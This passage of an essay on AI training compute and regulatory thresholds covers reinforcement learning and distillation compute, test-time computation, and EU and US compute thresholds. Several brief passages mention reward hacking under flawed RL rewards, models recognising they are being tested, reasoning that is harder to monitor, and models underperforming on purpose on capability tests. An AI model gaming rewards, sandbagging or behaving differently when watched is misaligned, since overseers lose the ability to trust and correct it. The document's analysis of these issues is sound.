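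Finally, a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to put smaller models through more intense reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is riskier. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments, and flawed rewards in any one of them can teach a model to misbehave to score higher. As evidence that better pretraining helps, he cites an automated audit of four Claude models, in which misbehaviour scores fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. He acknowledges that this evidence is thin, because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested. OpenAI has found that models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor.

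If Ivanov's result holds for closed models, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds, citing Anthropic's reply, that companies could use the time to find better ways of training.

### How much compute goes into reinforcement learning

DeepSeek reported using about 147,000 GPU-hours on reinforcement learning for R1 and R1-Zero together, about 5.5% of the 2.66 million it used to pretrain the underlying model, DeepSeek-V3. The usual estimate for R1, that reinforcement learning took about 20% as much compute as pretraining, is therefore probably too high. Epoch AI made that estimate in 2025, before DeepSeek reported its figures, from about 6 × 10^23 FLOP for reinforcement learning and 3.3 × 10^24 for pretraining.

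The share then grew quickly. A commenter on the forum post *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* estimates that reinforcement learning used nearly as much compute as pretraining in xAI's Grok 4, and possibly in GPT-5, both released in mid-2025. Leading companies rarely publish the split, so outsiders can only guess at the shares for 2026. For most Claude models released that year, Anthropic's disclosure puts pretraining and post-training combined at no more than 10^26 FLOP.

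Even when reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, leaving it out makes the total too low by only a factor of two, which is less than the uncertainty in many outside estimates. The bigger problem is that a FLOP spent on reinforcement learning can add far more ability than another FLOP of pretraining. R1-Zero's rise from 15.6% to 71% took about 101,000 GPU-hours, less than 4% of V3's pretraining time. A forecast based only on total compute, even with those hours included, would predict almost no improvement.

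Reinforcement learning compute can't keep growing indefinitely while adding little to total training compute. Raising it from 5.5% to 100% of pretraining compute is an 18-fold increase, but less than doubles the total. Another tenfold increase would then multiply the total by 5.5. According to the same forum comment, the recent acceleration in AI agents may be a one-time effect of reinforcement learning catching up, worth less than a year of progress on the longer trend.

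### Abilities from another model's training

Distillation lets a small "student" model benefit from the training of a larger "teacher". The student either learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each token, as Meta's small Llama models did, or trains on text generated by the teacher.

DeepSeek compared distillation with reinforcement learning on the same model, the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. After large-scale reinforcement learning, the model solved 47% of AIME 2024 problems. When DeepSeek instead fine-tuned it on about 800,000 examples prepared mostly with R1, it solved 72.6%. Even if the examples averaged 10,000 tokens each, one pass through them would take

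6 × (32 × 10^9) × (8 × 10^9) ≈ 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP

Pretraining the Qwen model takes about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, so each pass adds about 0.04% to that. The student needed so little compute because DeepSeek had already pretrained V3 and trained R1 with reinforcement learning. This also helps explain why the distilled Qwen model did better than Llama 3.1 405B in the study by Burden and colleagues.

### More computation at the time of use

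A trained model uses roughly two operations per active parameter for every token it writes. An answer with 30,000 tokens of reasoning from a model with 100 billion active parameters therefore takes

2 × (100 × 10^9) × 30,000 = 6 × 10^15 FLOP

A training run of 10^25 FLOP uses as much compute as 1.7 billion such answers. Longer reasoning helps because the model can break a problem into steps and go back to correct mistakes. The model can also make several attempts. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. Extra attempts help only if a person or program can recognise the right answer.

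In December 2024, the ARC Prize organisation tested a preview version of o3 on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. The model solved 75.7% of them within a limited budget and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. Training compute was the same in both tests. The 12-point gain is expensive, but users can choose to pay for it long after training has finished. Companies now sell this option. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) describes GPT-5 pro as a version with extended reasoning for more accurate answers.

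Tools can raise scores too. A model that can run code doesn't have to do long arithmetic one token at a time, and a model that can search the web doesn't need to have memorised every fact. Agent software connects the model to these tools, returns the results and lets it try again after an error. Raschka says that pretraining gives a model knowledge, post-training lets it access that knowledge, and agent software lets it apply it. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 pro correctly answered 30.7% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, without tools and 42% with search and a programming tool.

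Differences in the software around a model can matter as much as differences between models. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), which presents the study by Pimpale and colleagues, makes separate forecasts for agents with basic and highly optimised software, tools and prompts. On a test of fixing real software bugs, it predicted that basic agents would succeed 54% of the time in early 2026 and the best agents 87%. Test settings may also explain part of the three-point gap between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra in the index scores above, because Anthropic ran its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in the public one.

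### What belongs in the total

Erben and colleagues recommend that developers count, by default, all computation that directly contributes to updating the parameters of the model they deploy, and leave out only what meets set criteria for exclusion. This rule covers pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but not computation at the time of use, which doesn't change any parameters. The rule is difficult to apply when one computation produces training material for another.

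One of their case studies is DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. According to DeepMind, it played 4.9 million games, using 1,600 simulated continuations to choose each move. At about 200 moves a game, that makes up to 1.6 trillion evaluations by the neural network. The parameter updates used 1.4 billion board positions, and each took about three times the arithmetic of one evaluation. Leaving out the games would therefore remove more than 99% of the total training compute. Language models now learn in a similar way when they practise on problems and train on their own attempts.

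Distillation raises the same question about the teacher. The total for Llama 3.2 1B, which Meta cut down from Llama 3.1 8B and distilled from the 8B and 70B models, depends on which steps count:

| What the total includes | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| The small model's own training run | 6.6 × 10^22 |
| Also running the teachers to produce target scores | 1.9 × 10^23 |
| Also pretraining Llama 3.1 8B | 9.1 × 10^23 |
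| Also pretraining Llama 3.1 70B | 7.2 × 10^24 |

The second row assumes 40% utilisation for the 86,000 GPU-hours Meta spent on producing the scores. Its figure is somewhat too high for this model alone, because those hours were also used for the 3-billion-parameter version. From the first row to the last, the total for the same model grows about 110-fold, more than the 100-fold difference between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.

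Erben's rule clearly covers the first row. There is a good argument for including the 8B model's pretraining, since the small model kept some of the 8B model's parameters. The 70B model's pretraining is harder to classify because it updated only that model's own parameters, though the model's outputs later guided the updates to the small model. Leaving it out would omit compute that contributed to the small model's ability. If it were included, Meta would count the same 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP again for every student of that teacher, and a developer using another company's model as a teacher might not know the figure.

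Synthetic data, meaning training text written by a model, can take more compute to generate than to train on. A 405-billion-parameter model uses about 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP to write a trillion tokens. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on those tokens takes 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP, a seventeenth as much. Developers also usually discard some of the text, which never updates the model but had to be generated to find the good examples.

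The count leaves out an abandoned training run if none of its parameters end up in the deployed model. Such a run made no direct contribution to the model, even if the developer learned from it which settings to avoid. Kaplan notes that experiments still consume large amounts of compute, so a company can use far more compute in total than the figure for any model it releases.

A model made by averaging the parameters of several others retains updates from each of them. Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 10^24 FLOP, trains two copies of it in different skills with another 10^23 FLOP each, and averages the copies. The merged model's training compute is 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Adding the full training compute of the two copies would give 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, because it would count the shared pretraining twice.

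## Do the compute thresholds in law follow from the evidence?

One legal threshold falls in the middle of the claimed range. Since July 2025 the European Commission has treated training compute above 10^23 FLOP as a sign that a model is "general-purpose". Under the EU's AI Act, a company that offers such a model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The Commission's published reasons for choosing 10^23 are about how much compute developers usually spend on a small model, not about sharp gains in ability around that level.

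### A billion parameters and a lot of text

The AI Act defines a general-purpose model by its abilities. Such a model must show "significant generality" and perform a wide range of tasks competently. In an explanatory passage, lawmakers added that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should qualify, but they didn't specify how much data that means.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, combined size and data into a single number, training compute. In April 2025, its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* proposed a threshold of 10^22 FLOP, on the grounds that developers typically use about that much compute to train a billion-parameter model that generates text or images. The AI Office considered benchmarks "too immature" for this purpose and wanted a test that small companies could easily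 apply to themselves.

The European Commission based its earlier threshold on four models, with training compute ranging from 3 × 10^21 to 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. Three months later, in the final guidelines, it raised the threshold to 10^23 FLOP. It dropped the two models with the least compute, explaining that academic groups and nonprofits had trained such models purely for research, so they didn't represent the models the Act should cover. It kept the other two and added six. The table lists all eight, with compute recalculated where the Commission gives a token count.

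| Example | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10^22 |
| Model B (images) | 1 billion | not given | about 10^23 |
| Model C | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| Model D | 1.5 billion | 18 trillion | 1.7 × 10^23 |
| Model E | 1.7 billion | 36 trillion | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| Model F | 2.5 billion | 12 trillion | 1.8 × 10^23 |
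| Model G | 2.6 billion | 10 trillion | 1.6 × 10^23 |
| Model H | 1 billion | not given | 6.5 × 10^23 |

Model A has the most parameters but is below the threshold. Model H is probably below it too, if it is Llama 3.2 1B and its own training run took 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP. Model C has fewer than a billion parameters but is above the threshold.

These differences come mostly from how much text each developer used. A billion-parameter model reaches 10^23 FLOP only after about 17 trillion tokens, or 17,000 per parameter, whereas about 20 per parameter minimises loss for a given amount of compute. The corrected Chinchilla formula gives this model a loss of about 2.20. With the best balance of parameters and tokens, a developer could reach that loss using roughly 4 × 10^21 FLOP, or reach 2.03 using the full 10^23. The formula is only a rough guide at such extreme ratios, but it shows that 10^23 FLOP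 doesn't correspond to any particular level of ability.

Neither the AI Office nor the Commission mentions sharp gains, or anything like the table behind the 10^22 to 10^24 range, when explaining these figures. The Commission moved the threshold by a factor of ten because it changed its mind about which models were typical, with no new evidence about what models can do at either level. Research on emergent abilities may have influenced officials, but the published argument doesn't depend on it.

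The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" and allows exceptions in both directions. The threshold of 10^23 FLOP applies only to models that can generate language, or images or video from text, so a weather or chess model trained with 10^24 FLOP isn't covered. A model that only transcribes speech, enlarges images or writes songs doesn't count as general-purpose either, even if it passes the threshold. A broadly capable model counts even if it falls below the threshold. In April the AI Office also suggested that a model trained only on code might not count as general-purpose, but the final guidelines treat code as a kind of text and omit that example.

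With these exceptions, and with fairly light duties for most models, 10^23 FLOP is a defensible administrative line. But the threshold is based on the compute typical of a billion-parameter model, which rises as developers train small models on more text. If the Commission keeps updating the threshold in the same way, it will rise while better methods reduce the compute needed to perform a wide range of tasks, the ability the Act is supposed to identify.

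### 10^25 in Europe and 10^26 in the United States

The AI Act also sets a higher threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The Commission presumes that a model above it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and therefore poses systemic risk. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed or will pass the threshold. They must also test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

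These duties began in August 2025. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to bring older models into compliance.

The American figure comes from an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. It required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. According to the Institute for Law & AI, President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and California's governor had already vetoed SB 1047, a bill that combined a 10^26 threshold with a minimum compute cost of $100 million. But California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses 10^26, as does New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws impose their heaviest duties only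 on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, traces the high thresholds in American bills to Biden's order.

The computer scientist Sara Hooker complained in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that no government had justified either threshold. She pointed out that even far below 10^25 FLOP, larger models were more likely than smaller ones to produce toxic text and leak private data, so neither threshold marks the start of those problems.

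The thresholds make more sense as positions relative to the largest models of the time. Heim and Koessler (2024), in an earlier paper also called *Training Compute Thresholds*, placed models trained with 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP below the frontier at the time, those with 10^25 to 10^26 at it, and those with more beyond it. The EU had chosen to cover models at the frontier, and the US only future ones.

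Both thresholds now cover different groups of models, though neither has been amended. The largest training run of 2026 took nearly 10^27 FLOP, so the compute level for each group has risen by a factor of ten. The American threshold now covers models at the frontier. The European threshold also covers models trained with a tenth as much compute, which Heim and Koessler described in 2024 as a very cautious approach.

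### Raise it or lower it?

Erben and colleagues advised the Commission to raise the threshold for systemic risk from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. They argue that the lower threshold covers too many models, including older ones that probably pose no such risk, and that the regulator should concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced. Their forecasts of how many models would exceed 10^25 FLOP at various dates up to August 2026 had error bars running from 25 to 2,007, so they could not estimate the regulator's workload with any precision.

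A narrower forecast also suggests that the number of models above a fixed threshold will grow. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, projected total spending on compute and divided it among models of different sizes. They expect 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26. A threshold set one order of magnitude below the largest run to date would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year.

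In the historical data, models in each tenfold band of training compute together used about ten times as much compute as those in the band below, so each band contained roughly the same number of models. A threshold tied to the largest run always covers about one band, so the number of models above it stays steady, while a fixed threshold covers more bands every year. The data include only notable models, so the true counts are probably higher, especially well below the frontier.

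Anthropic (2026) took the opposite position to Erben's team, proposing a US federal law to cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the usual American figure. The law would apply only to developers that also earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic expects that dangerous models may need less compute over time, and wants a government agency to review the criteria at least once a year. According to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026), the company also asked Congress not to override state laws without a rigorous federal one.

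The two proposals conflict less than they appear to. Erben's team wanted to limit the number of models a European regulator has to examine, and the AI Act has no revenue test to help with that. In Anthropic's scheme, the financial test already excludes most developers, so a low compute threshold brings in few additional companies.

Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. This is strong evidence against raising the European threshold. If the Commission had followed the 2025 advice to raise the threshold, it would have had to designate those models one by one.

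### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler defend training compute as a way to decide which models deserve a closer look, because developers can estimate it before training and outsiders can check it. They think tests and risk assessments, rather than compute, should determine which safety measures a developer must take, and that a developer should be able to drop precautions that turn out to be unnecessary. They compare this use of compute to the EU's rules for online platforms, which require a risk assessment from any platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, whether or not it has caused harm.

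Hooker thinks the relation between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too fast, to support fixed thresholds. Small models increasingly beat much larger ones. Some of Hooker's examples compare parameter counts, which can mislead because a smaller model may take more compute to train. Llama 3.1 8B has less than a twentieth of GPT-3's parameters but took more than twice as much compute. Comparing compute directly still supports Hooker's argument, since DeepSeek-V2 outscored GPT-4 on graduate-level science questions with a twentieth of the compute.

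Erben and colleagues reply that the Commission can still designate a capable model below the threshold. This is a safeguard, but officials must first notice the model, usually after release, so they lose the early warning that made compute attractive as a measure. They may have to use this power often, because Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold gap in efficiency between developers. With that gap, an efficient developer could match an inefficient developer's 10^26 FLOP model using 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, well below both the European and American thresholds.

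Hooker also argues that researchers are bad at predicting which abilities appear at which scale, so nobody can know where to put the threshold. The evidence on forecasting supports this. Snell and colleagues could, at best, predict jumps in test scores for models trained with about four times as much compute. Heim and Koessler's proposal doesn't need such predictions, because developers would test every model above the threshold for dangerous abilities. If abilities sometimes appear suddenly, the largest new models deserve particular attention, since nobody has seen what that much compute can do. This is a reason to watch the frontier as it moves, but it doesn't support a fixed figure such as 10^23 or 10^26 FLOP.

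The defence of compute thresholds is weakest on what happens after pretraining. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining, because later stages usually added about 1% to the total, and at most about 14% in the large models they knew of. They also doubted that post-training could let a model skip several generations of scaling. Within a year, xAI may have used nearly as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pretraining for Grok 4, and OpenAI's o3 was well ahead of GPT-4.5 despite weaker pretraining. The Commission counts later stages when it assesses systemic risk, but its rules exclude compute used to train the teacher model in distillation, and no training threshold covers compute used when the model runs.

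Researchers also disagree about how easily developers could evade a threshold. Heim and Koessler think evasion is hard, since cutting compute normally produces a worse model. Hooker found a loophole in Biden's biology rule, which applied only to models trained "primarily" on biological sequences. A developer could avoid the rule by keeping such sequences just under half of the training data. The rule could also be too broad, since a protein model called xTrimoPGLM exceeded its 10^23 FLOP threshold sixfold without posing any clear new danger. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether the biology threshold made sense, because specialised biological tools need about a hundredth of the compute of general models and researchers know much less about how those tools scale.

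Checking a developer's figures is possible but difficult. Erben and colleagues suggest asking developers for two estimates, one based on the hardware and one on the model's size and data, and treating a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. The Commission's figure for Model H is almost ten times the likely true one, so honest mistakes can be nearly that large. Cloud companies' records would help, but about 75% of data centres are outside Europe.

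### The newest models, or every model with the same abilities

Much of the disagreement over where to set the threshold comes from differences in what it is for. A regulator might want to examine the most advanced models of the day to find out what is coming, or to cover every model that can do something dangerous, such as help make a biological weapon, however old or small it is.

These aims require the threshold to move in opposite directions. Even if 10^25 FLOP was right for both in 2024, the first aim requires it to rise about fivefold a year, along with the largest training runs, while the second requires it to fall as methods improve, by a factor of 2.8 a year at Ho's rate.

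| Year | Threshold for the most advanced models (FLOP) | Threshold for a fixed level of ability (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 2026 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 2028 | 6.3 × 10^27 | 1.6 × 10^23 |

By 2026 the two thresholds differ by a factor of 200, and no single threshold between them would serve both purposes. The falling threshold would also soon become impractical. By 2028 it would drop to 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. A run of that size costs about $230,000 at the fixed price used earlier, so a regulator would have to keep track of universities and small companies around the world.

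The AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities suggests the first aim, because it refers to the most advanced models. Heim and Koessler therefore think the 10^25 threshold should move with the frontier, and the Act requires the Commission to amend it as technology develops. Anthropic's proposal is closer to the second aim, since it starts from what a model would need in order to be dangerous.

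Even the second aim doesn't always require a lower threshold. If banks and hospitals improve their defences, a model that once posed a serious cyber threat may become tolerable. Researchers may also learn that some models are harmless. Cheaper hardware lets more people afford to train a model with 10^25 FLOP, but it doesn't change what that model can do. Heim and Koessler suspect that EU lawmakers confused these two things when they listed hardware efficiency as a reason to update the threshold.

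The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) warned a California working group that a threshold could cover harmless models while also missing dangerous ones. It wanted lawmakers to include a way to update the rules, and noted that the final draft of SB 1047 mostly lacked one.

### Tests, money and other measures

Capability tests measure what a model can do more directly than training compute does. In *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) suggest combining scores from about six benchmarks in science, mathematics, programming and general knowledge. The scores would be weighted using principal component analysis, as Ruan and colleagues did. A model would count as high-impact if its combined score matched that of a chosen reference model. To save effort, a developer whose model did badly on one test could skip the rest.

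Regulators can't run these tests until a model exists, and a failed test doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability, because a different prompt might bring it out. Developers might also make a model underperform on purpose, and some models can now distinguish tests from ordinary use. General exams may also be a poor measure of specific dangers. The reference model becomes outdated quickly. Hobbhahn and colleagues used GPT-4o as their example in 2025, and by late 2026 the best models scored about 50 points higher on Anthropic's index. The researchers recommend updating the tests and the reference model every six months.

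Limits based on a developer's size are easier to apply. A company knows its revenue, and one with $500 million a year can afford safety staff. But revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a developer's models are. A well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell could train a very capable model and stay exempt, as could a small team that builds on another company's open model. Anthropic's alternative test of $1 billion in research spending would cover the laboratory but not the small team.

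A threshold based on the cost of a training run would also have problems. Erben and colleagues cite about $7 million as the cost of 10^25 FLOP, while the fixed price used earlier gives $14 million, and neither figure includes salaries or failed experiments. Hardware gets cheaper every year, so a dollar limit would need frequent adjustment. The number of users is a better guide to how much harm a failure could do, but it is known only after release.

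Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with a moving one, selecting perhaps the top 5% to 10% of each year's models on an index that combines compute with tests for particular risks. This would keep the regulator's workload predictable, but some models would get extra scrutiny even in a year when none is dangerous. A developer also couldn't know before training whether its model would qualify, since that would depend on what its competitors released. Erben and colleagues raise a similar objection to tying the threshold to the largest run, and add that leading companies could then influence the threshold by choosing what to disclose.

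Another possible measure is effective compute, which adjusts raw compute for improvements in methods. In principle, a threshold based on effective compute would not become outdated as methods improve. But estimates of the rate of improvement range from 1.6-fold to 16-fold a year, and a regulator would need to know each company's confidential training methods to estimate it more precisely.

Governments can also decide case by case instead of setting a general rule. In June 2026, the Trump administration in effect limited how Anthropic could release its Mythos models and asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6, according to *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* by the American advocacy group ARI, which calls this a de facto licensing scheme. This approach lets officials respond to a particular model however much compute it took, but a company about to spend a billion dollars on training can't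 know whether it will be allowed to release the result.
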